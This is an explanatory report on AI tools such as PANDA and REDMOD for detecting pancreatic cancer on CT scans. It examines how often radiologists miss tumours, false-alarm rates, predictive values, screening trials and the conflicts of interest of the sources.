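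Chinese hospitals don't have to follow American advice. The advice also doesn't fully fit the Ningbo patients, because it covers people without symptoms, and Zhu says those patients had symptoms. Its reasoning applies most directly to patients like Fang, who had a scan for something unrelated to the pancreas.

### A backstop for hospitals without specialists

Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that PANDA might be more useful to trainees than to experienced specialists, and that some of the tumours it found should have been "super obvious" to a well-trained radiologist. But she thinks it could be a valuable backstop in hospitals with few specialists, because doctors' skills vary with where they work and how many cases they see.

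On this view, the software's value depends on who already reads the scans. It would find few extra tumours and still raise false alarms in a hospital where an expert examines the pancreas on every scan, but it could find many more in a small hospital where one general radiologist reads everything. Zhu's own comparison with a specialist supports this view, so the two surgeons probably disagree less than the Times report makes it seem.

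The hospitals that would gain most from PANDA's alerts are also the least able to check them. This is a problem for supporters, whose case relies both on specialists being scarce and on a doctor checking every alert. A general radiologist who couldn't see a tumour before the alert may not see it afterwards either, and would then have to send the patient elsewhere or trust the software. Simeone's position works only if such hospitals can get outside help.

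### Searching only among people at high risk

Hospitals can also limit false alarms by screening only groups in which the disease is more common. A larger share of the alerts will then be correct, even if the test is no more accurate.

Some doctors already screen people at higher risk without AI. Shen and colleagues explain that several medical societies recommend regular screening for people with certain inherited gene variants or several affected relatives, usually from age 50 and at least once a year. Doctors use MRI or endoscopic ultrasound, which show more lesions than CT. The Task Force's advice doesn't apply to these people.

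Screening people at high risk of pancreatic cancer has had encouraging but mixed results. In one comparison, doctors found 38.5% of the cancers in a screened high-risk group at stage I, compared with 10.3% among similar patients in an American cancer registry. But in another study of 2,500 people at high risk, 13 developed a dangerous new lesion, typically 11 months after their previous examination. In 77% of those cases the lesion had already grown beyond the pancreas when doctors found it, so even yearly checks can be too slow.

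A bigger limitation is that 85% to 90% of people who get pancreatic cancer have no known family history or inherited syndrome that would have qualified them for such a programme. Researchers have therefore turned to people who have recently developed diabetes, because a hidden cancer can raise blood sugar up to three years before doctors diagnose it. Most people with new diabetes don't have cancer, so researchers narrow the group with the ENDPAC score, which is based on age and recent changes in weight and blood sugar.

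The Task Force counts people with new diabetes as part of the general population, so it advises against screening them too. Clinical Correlations' *Is It Time to Rethink Pancreatic Cancer Screening for High-Risk Patients?* objects to applying the D grade to people with known risk factors. That objection is fair for people with new diabetes, but the Task Force already exempts people with inherited or familial risk. It also says that studies of people with new diabetes may be worthwhile if screening first proves beneficial in people at higher risk.

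Veeva's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer* describes an American trial with 8,869 participants. In one group, researchers calculate each participant's ENDPAC score and scan the abdomen only if it is above zero. They follow the other group through medical records.

### How REDMOD reads a pancreas that looks normal

Goenka's own project follows this high-risk approach. He leads the Mayo Clinic group that developed REDMOD, short for "Radiomics-based Early Detection Model". PANDA learned from tumours that a radiologist could outline on a contrast-enhanced scan, whereas REDMOD looks for cancer before any tumour is visible, even with contrast dye.

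Radiomics turns an image into a large set of measurements. The software outlines the pancreas automatically, measures how brightness varies from point to point, and compares the results with those from people who didn't develop cancer. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), 90% of the selected measurements describe texture after wavelet filtering, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. A radiologist might easily overlook a patch of tissue that has normal average brightness but an unusually uneven fine pattern.

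To test the idea on cancers that doctors hadn't yet found, the researchers used abdominal CT scans from 219 patients. The scans had looked normal, but the patients were diagnosed with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma between three months and about three years later. The comparison group was 1,243 people who remained free of the disease for up to three years, according to BMJ Group, whose journal Gut published the study in April 2026. HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* reports that the researchers trained REDMOD on 969 people from the two groups and tested it on the other 493, 63 of whom were later diagnosed with cancer.

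REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 patients who later had cancer (73.0%). Two experienced abdominal radiologists, who read the same scans without knowing the outcomes, averaged 38.9%. The software typically flagged patients 475 days before they were diagnosed. The gap was wider for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, where the software flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before* notes that this last comparison is based on few cases.

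Headlines rarely mention REDMOD's specificity of 81.1%, which means it flagged nearly one in five people who didn't have cancer. The radiologists' specificity averaged 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, so they raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Comparing the 73% of cancers REDMOD caught with the radiologists' 39% therefore somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because radiologists would also catch more cancers if they flagged more people. In two other groups without cancer, REDMOD's specificity was 81.3% among 539 people and 87.5% among 80.

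With these figures, REDMOD would raise far too many false alarms for the kind of screening that PANDA does. Among 100,000 people of whom 12 have cancer, it would find about nine of the cancers and flag about 18,900 healthy people. If doctors used it only on 1,000 people with new diabetes and other warning signs, 30 of whom had a hidden cancer, it would find about 22 of the cancers and raise about 183 false alarms. Roughly one in nine of the people it flagged would have cancer, which may well be enough to justify more tests despite the false alarms.

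It is also unclear what those tests should be. After a PANDA alert, doctors can order a contrast-enhanced CT, which usually shows whether there is a tumour. REDMOD already uses contrast-enhanced CT, and it is designed to flag people whose tumours nobody can see on the scan. Goenka suggests closer monitoring, molecular imaging or endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample, but says researchers have not yet defined the right procedure. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) describes REDMOD as a research tool that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved for use in patients or for screening.

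### The AI-PACED trial

The next test of REDMOD is a small trial called AI-PACED, which began in March 2026. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer*, participants must be between 50 and 85, have developed diabetes within the previous 180 days and have an ENDPAC score of at least three. The trial excludes people with known hereditary cancer syndromes.

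Participants choose one of three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute. One group has a contrast-enhanced CT and gives blood at the start, after six months and after a year. Another only gives blood, and for the third, researchers only follow medical records. The researchers will follow everyone's records for up to three years to learn whether the scans find cancers earlier and how many false alarms and extra procedures they cause.

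That last aim addresses Goenka's complaint about PANDA. But Mayo Clinic's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* is listed as a feasibility study with only 100 participants. Even in a high-risk group, probably only a few of them will have cancer. Participants also choose their own group, so those who opt for scans may differ in health or caution from those who don't. The trial can show whether people will turn up for repeated scans and roughly how many alerts doctors must handle, but not whether screening helps anyone live longer.

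Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a pathology professor at Queen Mary University of London who did not work on REDMOD, also prefers screening people at high risk. She told Live Science that general screening won't be feasible because pancreatic cancer is fairly uncommon. She said doctors could instead monitor people with a family history, cancer-related mutations or new diabetes.

### Who has a stake in the answer

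Most participants in this debate have something to gain. Zhang works for the research arm of Alibaba, which builds PANDA. Zhu is vice president of a hospital running a clinical trial of the software. Xinhua and China Daily belong to the Chinese state, whose health authorities issued guidelines in 2025 to promote AI in medicine.

Goenka also has a stake, as the senior author of the REDMOD paper and the principal investigator of AI-PACED. Wang mentioned that Goenka researches early diagnosis but not that he was developing his own software. His interest seems to be academic rather than financial, since the REDMOD paper declares no conflicts of interest and its outside funding came from the National Institutes of Health and charitable foundations. Crnogorac-Jurcevic is developing a urine test that she hopes doctors will combine with a tool like REDMOD.

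These interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as Zhu's judgement that the software saved particular patients. They don't affect the arithmetic of rare diseases or the fact that hospitals already have the scans.

### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about things researchers can measure, such as whether doctors miss the tumours that PANDA finds. The case for using it everywhere depends on such misses being common even in good hospitals, while Simeone's argument depends only on their being common where specialists are scarce.

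Goenka's objection becomes much weaker if only a few people are called back for each cancer found and a single scan reassures most of them. The Task Force would also want to know whether patients live longer, because finding more cancers could otherwise just mean more operations. For county hospitals, the crucial question is whether anyone can check the alerts and treat the patients.

If the method also works for other cancers, hospitals could check one scan for several diseases and would be more likely to find something important. But each extra check would produce more false alarms.

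## Do doctors really miss what the software finds?

Doctors do miss some of the tumours that PANDA finds, though probably fewer than the headlines suggest. The best evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who ran the software on scans of 20,530 people at the Shanghai centre. It found five cancers that doctors had not diagnosed at the visit when the patient had the scan. How often this happens elsewhere depends on why doctors miss tumours.

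### What "missed" can mean

Some tumours leave traces in a scan that even an expert studying the pancreas carefully would not see. Others are visible, but the radiologist overlooks them because he or she is inexperienced, tired or in a hurry. Sometimes the radiologist hardly looks at the pancreas because another doctor ordered the scan to check the lungs or kidneys.

The best remedy depends on why doctors miss tumours. Better training would help radiologists notice visible tumours they overlook, but not tumours they can't see, which take software or a different kind of scan to find. If radiologists miss tumours mainly because they are concentrating on other organs, PANDA could be useful even in a hospital full of experts.

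Fang's case fits this last explanation best. He had a chest scan for a cough, and Xinhua notes that the pancreas was not the focus. The initial report showed no abnormalities, according to CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster. But nobody has said whether an expert looking at the pancreas would have seen the tumour. Some neuroendocrine tumours are hard to see on scans without dye, so Fang's may have been invisible.

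The other well-known cases are just as hard to classify. When Qiu asked why his scan report hadn't mentioned a lesion, a doctor told him that the naked eye couldn't see it, according to 郜 and 张. In the Ifeng post, Zhu says doctors would not have thought of the pancreas in the case of the 65-year-old man with dizziness, because problems there usually cause abdominal pain. The scan of Kai Cao's teacher showed slight abnormalities that everyone had overlooked while checking the lungs, and PANDA flagged the same images when Cao later ran it on them. In all three cases, though, the doctors already knew about the cancer when they explained the miss, and a faint shadow is much easier to see once you know where it is.

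### What radiologists can see when they look

In a reader study, many doctors judge the same scans without knowing the diagnoses. Cao and colleagues ran two of these studies, which are a fairer way to find out what is visible on a scan.

Thirty-three readers from 12 institutions took part in the study on non-contrast CT. Eleven were specialists in pancreatic imaging, 11 were general radiologists and 11 were residents, doctors still training in radiology. They all looked at scans of the same 291 patients, of whom 108 had ductal adenocarcinoma, 67 had another lesion and 116 had a normal pancreas. The readers had no time limit and had to put each patient into one of those three groups. At least a month later they judged the scans again, this time with PANDA's outlines and probabilities.

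In the other study, another 15 pancreatic specialists, all from the Shanghai centre, judged the same 291 patients using contrast-enhanced scans, which give a much clearer picture, as well as non-contrast ones. They had each read an average of 907 pancreatic CT scans in the previous year. PANDA still had only the non-contrast scans.

Cao and colleagues mainly report how far the readers' averages were from PANDA's. Combining those differences with PANDA's own scores gives these sensitivities:

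| Who judged the scans | Dye? | Noticed a lesion of any kind | Recognised ductal adenocarcinoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 readers | No | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| The same readers, with PANDA's help | No | 88.7% | 79.0% |
| 15 pancreatic specialists | Yes | 92.0% | 79.6% |
| PANDA alone | No | 94.9% | 92.6% |

The most quoted result is PANDA's 34.1-point lead over the 33 readers in recognising ductal adenocarcinoma. A third of those readers were residents, although the Ifeng post presents the result as a lead over experienced radiologists. Some residents did very badly, and one recognised only 18 of the 108 cancers.

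The gap also overstates how hard the cancers were to see. If a reader noticed a tumour but thought it was something other than ductal adenocarcinoma, the researchers counted that as a miss. At noticing lesions of any kind, the readers were only 14.7 percentage points behind PANDA. Even if every lesion they failed to notice was a ductal adenocarcinoma, they noticed about 68% of those cancers on average, and the real figure is probably higher. Noticing a mass matters most in a hospital, because a radiologist who sees something odd can recommend a contrast-enhanced CT to find out what it is.

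So most of these tumours were visible without dye to a doctor who was looking for them, but many were large, and only 14 of the ductal adenocarcinomas were under two centimetres.

Using PANDA raised the 33 readers' sensitivity for ductal adenocarcinoma by 20.5 percentage points. Readers who didn't specialise in the pancreas improved most, and the residents came close to the specialists. With PANDA, the group did about as well on scans without contrast dye as the 15 specialists did on scans with it.

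But the readers still did worse with PANDA than PANDA did alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Cao and colleagues suggest that general radiologists might doubt its results, which could easily happen in a hospital too.

### Why these results don't settle the question

Unusual conditions in the reader studies could have made the readers look worse or better than they normally are.

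The 33 readers knew only each patient's age and sex. A radiologist can normally find out about symptoms, blood tests and earlier scans, all of which make a tumour easier to recognise. The readers also had little training in judging the pancreas on scans taken without dye, and might well improve with practice.

But the readers knew they were looking for pancreatic lesions and that lesions were more common than usual among these patients, 37% of whom had ductal adenocarcinoma. Anyone in that position would examine every pancreas closely, whereas a radiologist checking a chest scan for pneumonia might barely glance at the pancreas. The studies therefore can't show how often doctors miss a tumour while looking for something else.

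PANDA also had an advantage because the patients came from the centre that supplied its training data, but the advantage was probably small. At the nine other hospitals, its sensitivity for recognising ductal adenocarcinoma was only slightly lower, at 90.1%.

A more basic limitation is that doctors had already found all 175 lesions in these studies. The researchers knew what the lesions were because surgeons had removed them. The results show that many pancreatic cancers are hard to recognise on a non-contrast scan alone, but they don't measure how many cancers doctors miss in ordinary care, when they can order another test.

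### The 31 missed lesions

To measure that, Cao and colleagues included everyone who had a suitable scan during two periods. The first round covered December 2021 and included 16,420 people. Over half had come for a check-up, and the rest were emergency patients, outpatients and inpatients. The second covered the first ten days of February 2022 and included 4,110 people. The researchers ran the software on these scans between July and October 2022 and compared its results with the doctors' conclusions.

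They counted a lesion as missed only if it was absent from the patient's diagnosis at the original visit. This is stricter than checking the radiologist's report, because another doctor or test may have caught something that the radiologist left out. The software found 31 missed lesions:

| Type of lesion | First round | Second round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ductal adenocarcinoma | 1 | 1 | 2 |
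| Neuroendocrine tumour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cancer that had spread from elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasm | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tumour next to the pancreas | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pancreatitis | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Serous growths and other cysts | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| **All missed lesions** | **26** | **5** | **31** |

The paper reports five cancers, presumably those in the first three rows. Most of the others were cysts or inflammation. Some of these are worth knowing about, especially the three intraductal growths, which can turn into cancer. But finding a harmless cyst may only lead to more scans, with no benefit to the patient.

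Doctors had also found eight of the 26 first-round lesions before the researchers ran PANDA. One was the ductal adenocarcinoma, which was already at stage T2 (two to four centimetres across). An alert in December 2021 would have brought that diagnosis forward by less than a year. Another of the eight was an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel.

The researchers invited the other 18 patients for an MRI scan, but only one came because of the Covid-19 pandemic. That patient, a 57-year-old, had a 1.5-centimetre neuroendocrine tumour, which surgeons removed in a minimally invasive operation. (Qiu, a different patient, was also 57 and had the same type of tumour, but he was scanned in Ningbo after November 2024.) The other 17 didn't have the MRI, so it is less certain what their lesions were.

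Xinhua gave a more flattering account of this study, reporting that the missed lesions included "two early-stage cancers later cured by surgery". The paper it cites describes only one patient who had curative surgery. Xinhua may have counted both neuroendocrine tumours, or heard about an operation that took place after the paper came out.

### How often doctors missed a cancer

Five missed cancers among 20,530 people is about one in 4,100. For ductal adenocarcinoma alone, it is about one in 10,000.

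The two rounds included 76 people with ductal adenocarcinoma, and PANDA found only two whose doctors had missed it. That low number may partly reflect who the patients were. The centre specialises in pancreatic disease, so many of them had probably come because a doctor already suspected cancer. The 76 cases were among 20,530 people, or about 370 per 100,000, which is roughly 30 times the yearly rate of new cases assumed in Jin's example.

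We can learn little about opportunistic screening from those patients. A better measure would be the share of unsuspected cancers that doctors missed, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 76 were unsuspected. If only four were, for example, doctors missed half of them.

There may also have been cancers that both the doctors and PANDA missed. The researchers checked patients' outcomes less than a year after their scans, and a small tumour could easily have gone unnoticed for longer than that.

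### Were the tumours "super obvious"?

Simeone told Wang that some of the tumours in this research should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. If she was right, doctors overlooked tumours that were visible. The reader study partly supports her, since the 33 readers noticed most of the lesions even without dye.

The usual reply is that many hospitals don't have such radiologists, so the person who reads the scan may miss a tumour that is obvious to Simeone. The residents' results show how much this can matter.

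A second reply, which Simeone's argument doesn't cover, is that a hospital can have excellent pancreatic specialists and still miss an obvious tumour because none of them saw the scan. Doctors missed the 31 lesions at a leading pancreatic centre with at least 15 specialists in pancreatic imaging, but specialists can't read every scan. Cao and colleagues say that the experience of the radiologists who first read the scans varied widely between check-ups, emergencies, outpatient clinics and wards. So PANDA could be useful in some well-staffed hospitals too.

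### How many of the Ningbo cancers had doctors missed?

Early figures suggest that doctors had not missed every cancer PANDA found in Ningbo, though news reports often give that impression. In March 2025, Qian reported that the software had found six early cancers among 40,000 patients, two of which were not visible in routine examinations. The Ifeng post gives a total of eight cancers, including the six early ones, for what seems to be the same group. Doctors may well have found most of the eight without PANDA.

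By the end of 2025, the hospital had run the software on more than 180,000 scans and counted about two dozen cancers. The reports disagree about how many of these doctors had missed:

- Wang writes that "several" of the patients' scans had raised no alarms before PANDA flagged them.
- Xinhua says that "many" of the cancers had never triggered an alert.
- 郜 and 张 describe all 24 as overlooked lesions.

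Wang's version is the most believable because it is based on an interview with Zhu and fits the early figures. Doctors may have missed a quarter of the first eight patients. If they missed the same share of the 24, that would be six patients. This is a rough guess, but even six would be a useful result for a single hospital.

The latest total is harder to interpret. According to 夏, by early August 2026 the software had found 84 cancers in over 240,000 scans. The roughly 60,000 scans added since the previous total yielded about 60 cancers, or one in 1,000, compared with one in 7,500 before. PANDA can't have improved that much, since it already caught most cancers in earlier tests. The hospital may have started counting cancers that doctors already suspected, or its new clinic for the early detection of pancreatic cancer may be attracting patients at higher risk. 夏 doesn't say how many of the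 84 cancers the doctors had missed, so it's unclear how many people owe their diagnosis to the software.

### What other groups have found

Other researchers have compared different software with radiologists, and their results make it more believable that a program can see things doctors don't.

The largest comparison is PANORAMA, an international study that used contrast-enhanced CT. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, trained a system on patients from the Netherlands and the United States and tested it on 1,130 patients from other hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. They asked 68 radiologists from 12 countries to read the scans of 391 of those patients, of whom 144 had ductal adenocarcinoma. The software had an AUC of 0.92, and the radiologists averaged 0.88.

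AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows how sensitivity rises as a reader accepts more false alarms, and the area under it summarises performance at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen patient with cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The software therefore ranked the patient with cancer as more suspicious in about 92 of 100 such pairs, and the average radiologist did so in about 88.

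That difference is real but not huge, and the test didn't much resemble radiologists' ordinary work. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* (Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko, 2026) points out that the radiologists had no medical histories or earlier scans, couldn't consult colleagues and knew they were looking for cancer. The tumours were also large, typically about three centimetres across, and only 6% were at stage T1, which means two centimetres or less. The software's specificity was 84.6%, so it flagged about 15% of the people without cancer. Hunsaker and colleagues consider PANDA's test on consecutive patients a more realistic guide to screening.

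PANORAMA shows that radiologists can fail to recognise a fairly large tumour even when the scan uses contrast dye and they know what they are looking for, but not what they miss on non-contrast CT.

Takeru Yamaguchi of Kobe University and colleagues tested that in *Deep Learning Detection of Direct and Indirect Imaging Findings*, which the journal Radiology published in June 2026. They used data from 2,251 patients to build and test two models, one for scans with dye and one for scans without. Besides looking for the tumour itself, both models look for shrunken tissue and for a narrowed or widened pancreatic duct. Yamaguchi's team compared them with six readers of varying experience. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Enhance Non-Contrast and Contrast-Enhanced CT Detection of Pancreatic Cancer?*, and AuntMinnie report these sensitivities:

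| Cancers | Software | Average of six readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without dye, all sizes | 84% | 53.4% |
| Without dye, two centimetres or less | 86% | 41.1% |
| With dye, all sizes | 99% | 88.9% |
| With dye, two centimetres or less | 98% | 82.6% |

The readers recognised 53.4% of pancreatic cancers on CT without contrast dye, close to the 58.5% in Cao and colleagues' study, which had different doctors, patients and researchers. Radiologists therefore probably recognise only a little over half of pancreatic cancers on such scans, and a lower share of small ones.

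But the size of the software's lead is misleading. Without dye, its AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.91, so the readers were almost as good at telling which patients looked more suspicious. They caught far fewer cancers mainly because they needed stronger evidence before diagnosing one, while the software raised more false alarms. Some of the tumours they "missed" may have looked slightly odd to them, but not odd enough to diagnose as cancer. Needing stronger evidence can't explain why the 33 readers did worse than PANDA, because PANDA had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity.

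The readers in Yamaguchi's study took about 63 to 78 seconds per patient on average, and they had to judge only the pancreas. A radiologist reading a chest scan of a patient with a cough also has to check the lungs, heart and bones, and is unlikely to spend a minute on the pancreas.

The study has its own weaknesses. Yamaguchi's team relied on experts' agreement to decide what the scans showed, and didn't test whether the models could tell cancer from other diseases of the pancreas. The patients were also ethnically similar.

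The REDMOD study gives some evidence of how many tumours doctors overlook and how many are invisible. On scans that had originally looked normal, its two radiologists flagged about 39% of the patients who later had cancer, but also about 8% of the people who didn't. Allowing for those false alarms, perhaps a third of the cancer patients' scans contained something an expert could see. The rest probably didn't, yet REDMOD flagged many of those patients too. According to BMJ Group, the researchers describe what it detects as signs of "stage 0" cancer in a normal pancreas. These were contrast-enhanced scans, so the proportions could be quite different for the tumours that PANDA finds.

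### Independent tests of PANDA

All published tests of PANDA appear to come from groups with ties to DAMO Academy or its partner hospitals. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the 2023 research because the hospitals' ethics boards don't allow most of the scans to be made public, although researchers can apply for access to summary data. The PANORAMA team, by contrast, has published its software, code and training data.

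DAMO Academy's partners are running trials. Shanghai Changhai Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Early Screening of Pancreatic Cancer and High-Risk Tracing* describes one that plans to enrol 5,000 people who have routine non-contrast scans for reasons unrelated to the pancreas. Jin leads it, five regional hospitals are taking part and DAMO Academy provides technical support. These are the right kind of patients, but 5,000 is too few to measure how often doctors miss cancer, because at the rate in Cao and colleagues' study the group would include only about one missed case.

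The PANDA Pro trial at Zhejiang University is much larger, but it has no published results either. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva record that lists it as completed gives 82,536 participants and scans from March to August 2024, so that record may describe an older version of the trial's plan.

The trial improves on the 2023 test in an important way. According to TrialX, it leaves out scans ordered by pancreatic surgeons or cancer specialists, and patients whose local hospital had already found a mass, so most of the remaining patients should be people whose doctors didn't suspect pancreatic cancer. The researchers will also call back patients whose radiologist reported something in the pancreas but whose doctors did nothing about it. If it is a tumour, the radiologist saw it but the patient still goes untreated.

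The trial may be unable to show what radiologists would have missed without the software, because it excludes scan reports that they wrote "without referring to AI". Taken literally, this rule means that every radiologist in the trial will have seen the software's result before writing the report, though the wording may simply be a bad translation. The 2024 plan for testing PANDA Plus at several hospitals, which Epistemonikos lists, would have avoided the problem by recording radiologists' opinions before and after they saw the software's result. It would also have followed patients with negative reports to see who later developed cancer, which would have revealed tumours that both the radiologist and the software had missed.

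## How many false alarms come with each cancer found?

By the end of 2025, PANDA had raised nearly 60 alerts in Ningbo for every pancreatic cancer it helped find. Doctors dismissed most of the alerts after looking at the scans, but for each cancer found, they judged that 12 or 13 people needed more tests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tests involve and how many of those people had nothing wrong with them.

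### Working out the predictive value

The positive predictive value depends on a test's sensitivity and specificity, and on the prevalence, which is the share of the people scanned who have the disease:

PPV = (*sensitivity* × *prevalence*) / (*sensitivity* × *prevalence* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *prevalence*))

The top of the fraction is the share of scanned people who have cancer and get an alert. The bottom is that share plus the share who get an alert but don't have cancer.

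Cao and colleagues base their estimate on 13 ductal adenocarcinomas per 100,000 adults. They expect PANDA to find 11 of the 13, a sensitivity of about 85%, and to raise 100 false alarms at a specificity of 99.9%. The predictive value is then 11 / (11 + 100), or about 10%. At a specificity of 99%, PANDA would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the predictive value would fall to about 1%, as in Jin's example.

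Even if PANDA caught all 13 cancers, its predictive value would rise only to 11.5%. The false-alarm rate affects the predictive value far more, but Cao and colleagues could measure it only roughly. They tested PANDA Plus, the version with 99.9% specificity, on 4,110 people, so that figure is based on a handful of false alarms. Their uncertainty range for specificity in recognising ductal adenocarcinoma is 99.7% to 100%. At 99.7%, PANDA would raise about 300 false alarms per 100,000 people, and its predictive value would be 3.5%.

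The figure of 13 is also less reliable than it looks. It matches the number of new cases in a year, which Jin told 郜 and 张 is 12 to 15 per 100,000, but the formula should use the number of people who have an undiagnosed tumour that the software can detect on the day of the scan. That number is about half the yearly one if tumours become detectable six months before doctors would normally find them, and about double if they become detectable two years before. Hospital patients also tend to be older and sicker than the average adult, so a larger share of them will have cancer.

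### Why the Shanghai test reached 56%

In the first round of the Shanghai test, 56% of PANDA's positive results for ductal adenocarcinoma were correct, far above the 10% that Cao and colleagues expect in the general population. Of the 16,420 people in that round, 44 had this cancer. PANDA flagged 42 of them, along with about 33 people who did not have it.

The predictive value was so high because 268 per 100,000 of these patients had the cancer, about 20 times the rate in the general population. Among 100,000 people with only 13 cancers, PANDA with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about 12 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, giving a predictive value of about 6%. A hospital that checks ordinary chest scans should expect a predictive value much closer to 6% than to 56%.

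### The Ningbo counts

Journalists have reported several running totals from the Ningbo hospital:

| Date of the count | Checked so far | Pancreatic cancers | Early ones | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 40,000 people | Not given | 6 | Qian |
| End of March 2025 | Over 30,000 people | Not given | 7 | Cui |
| Probably early 2025 | Over 40,000 people | 8 | 6 | The Ifeng post |
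| End of 2025 | Over 180,000 scans | About 24 | 14 | Wang |
| Early August 2026 | Over 240,000 scans | 84 | 43 | 夏 |

The counts from early 2025 differ slightly, and only Wang's report gives the number of alerts. PANDA had flagged about 1,400 scans, or 0.8% of the total, and doctors decided that about 300 of those needed follow-up.

Fewer than 2% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis (24 of 1,400), compared with about 8% of the cases that doctors wanted to follow up (24 of 300). For early cancers alone, the shares were 1% and just under 5%.

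The true yield could be somewhat higher, because the hospital didn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up, and some of the people it didn't reach may have had cancer. But doctors would probably have found some of the 24 cancers without PANDA.

### Why the alert rate was so much higher than 0.1%

At the published false-alarm rate of 0.1%, PANDA would have raised about 180 false alarms in the 180,000 scans in Ningbo. It raised 1,400 alerts, but it didn't necessarily do worse there. PANDA also flags cysts, pancreatitis and other disease in or near the pancreas, and the published rate doesn't count those alerts as false alarms.

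Benign disease is common enough to explain most of the gap. In the first Shanghai round, PANDA correctly flagged nearly 110 people who had a lesion other than ductal adenocarcinoma, about 0.65% of everyone scanned. The same rate in Ningbo would have produced nearly 1,200 alerts. With 180 false alarms and two dozen cancers added, the total would be very close to 1,400.

That match is partly luck. The Shanghai centre specialises in the pancreas, so its patients probably have more pancreatic disease than Ningbo's, and Ningbo's real false-alarm rate is probably above 0.1%. Ningbo's patients were also in a hospital, and sick people have more abnormalities that can cause false alarms. The original PANDA wrongly flagged only 0.2% of people who had come to the Shanghai centre for a check-up, but the average for the whole round was 1%, so the rate among hospital patients must have been above 1%.

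A less favourable possibility is that the hospital counted only PANDA's alerts for suspected cancer. Nearly all of the 1,400 alerts would then be false alarms, and the false-alarm rate would be almost 0.8%, about four times the rate for ductal adenocarcinoma in the first Shanghai round. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 1,400 alerts or said which version of PANDA the hospital uses.

The number of false alarms per cancer found can depend heavily on what counts as an alert. The Hangzhou Daily article *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查* (王, 吴 and 张, 2026) describes a DAMO Academy system that checks scans for several diseases in Hangzhou's Yuhang district. From May 2026 it processed 145,900 scans and raised over 3,400 high-risk and 10,500 medium-risk alerts, and doctors confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses. At best, one in 26 high-risk alerts was right, or about one in 107 if medium-risk alerts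 are included.

### The jump in 2026

Between the end of 2025 and early August 2026, the number of cancers found in Ningbo more than tripled, from about 24 to 84, while the number of scans rose by a third. If alerts and follow-ups had continued at the earlier rate, the extra 60,000 scans would have produced about 470 alerts and 100 follow-ups. It is hard to believe that 60 of those 100 people had a pancreatic cancer that nobody had suspected.

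The earlier count looks much more like the result of opportunistic screening. A rate of 13 per 100,000 would give about 23 ductal adenocarcinomas in 180,000 scans, and the hospital reported 20. At that rate, the next 60,000 scans should have added about eight.

Neither 夏 nor anyone else has published a reason for the jump. The most likely reasons are still that the hospital has begun counting cancers doctors already suspected, or that its early-detection clinic has attracted more high-risk people, perhaps because of the publicity in January. But the clinic may not be new, since the Ifeng post links its opening to the start of the trial in November 2024. 夏 doesn't say how many alerts there were, so we can't calculate a predictive value for the 84 cancers.

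In the August figures, 43 of the 84 cancers were early, and one more was in situ, meaning it had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Surgeons had performed 38 operations intended to cure. The other patients with early cancers may have been waiting for surgery, too frail for it or unwilling to have it. About 40 patients had cancers that were no longer early, so PANDA's alert may have come too late to change much for them.

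The PANDA Pro trial at Zhejiang University should give a cleaner count. It excludes patients who had a contrast-enhanced CT, an MRI or a PET-CT at the same time as the ordinary scan, because their doctors were probably already looking for something. Tundra Space, a website that republishes trial records, lists the trial's completion date as August 2027.

### What happens after an alert

After every alert in Ningbo, a doctor first looks at the scan, and the patient doesn't have to do anything. This check would have removed most of the false alarms in Shanghai, where the original PANDA raised 156 in the first round. In 80 of those cases, the patient had another disease in or near the pancreas that a radiologist should know about. Radiologists could easily rule out 70 of the other 76, leaving six doubtful cases among more than 16,000 people.

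At this stage, the doctor could dismiss a real cancer. Doctors in Ningbo dismissed about 1,100 alerts, and nobody has reported what became of those patients. PANDA is meant to find tumours that doctors can't see, so a doctor who sees nothing on the scan can't be sure that the alert was false.

If the doctor thinks the alert might be right, someone phones the patient. Kai Cao, first author of the PANDA paper, told 郜 and 张 that when contacting patients, doctors have to avoid frightening healthy people and putting them through expensive, invasive tests. Goenka's objection is almost the same. Zhu told Wang that some patients may refuse to come back because they think the hospital just wants their money. Those patients would have been frightened without finding out whether they were ill.

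The next test is usually a contrast-enhanced CT, which adds cost, radiation and a risk of an allergic reaction. MRI uses no X-rays. Ding Zhen, an endoscopy specialist in Guangzhou, compares MRI to a telescope that shows the pancreas and everything around it, and endoscopic ultrasound to a magnifying glass. In China National Radio's *早期胰腺癌不易察觉 高危人群宜每年筛查* (2026), Ding says both find small lesions better than ordinary abdominal ultrasound.

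Endoscopic ultrasound is the most unpleasant of these tests, and patients often need sedation or an anaesthetic. It lets the doctor take a tissue sample with a needle, which Ding says may be necessary for a solid lump. The needle can occasionally cause bleeding or pancreatitis.

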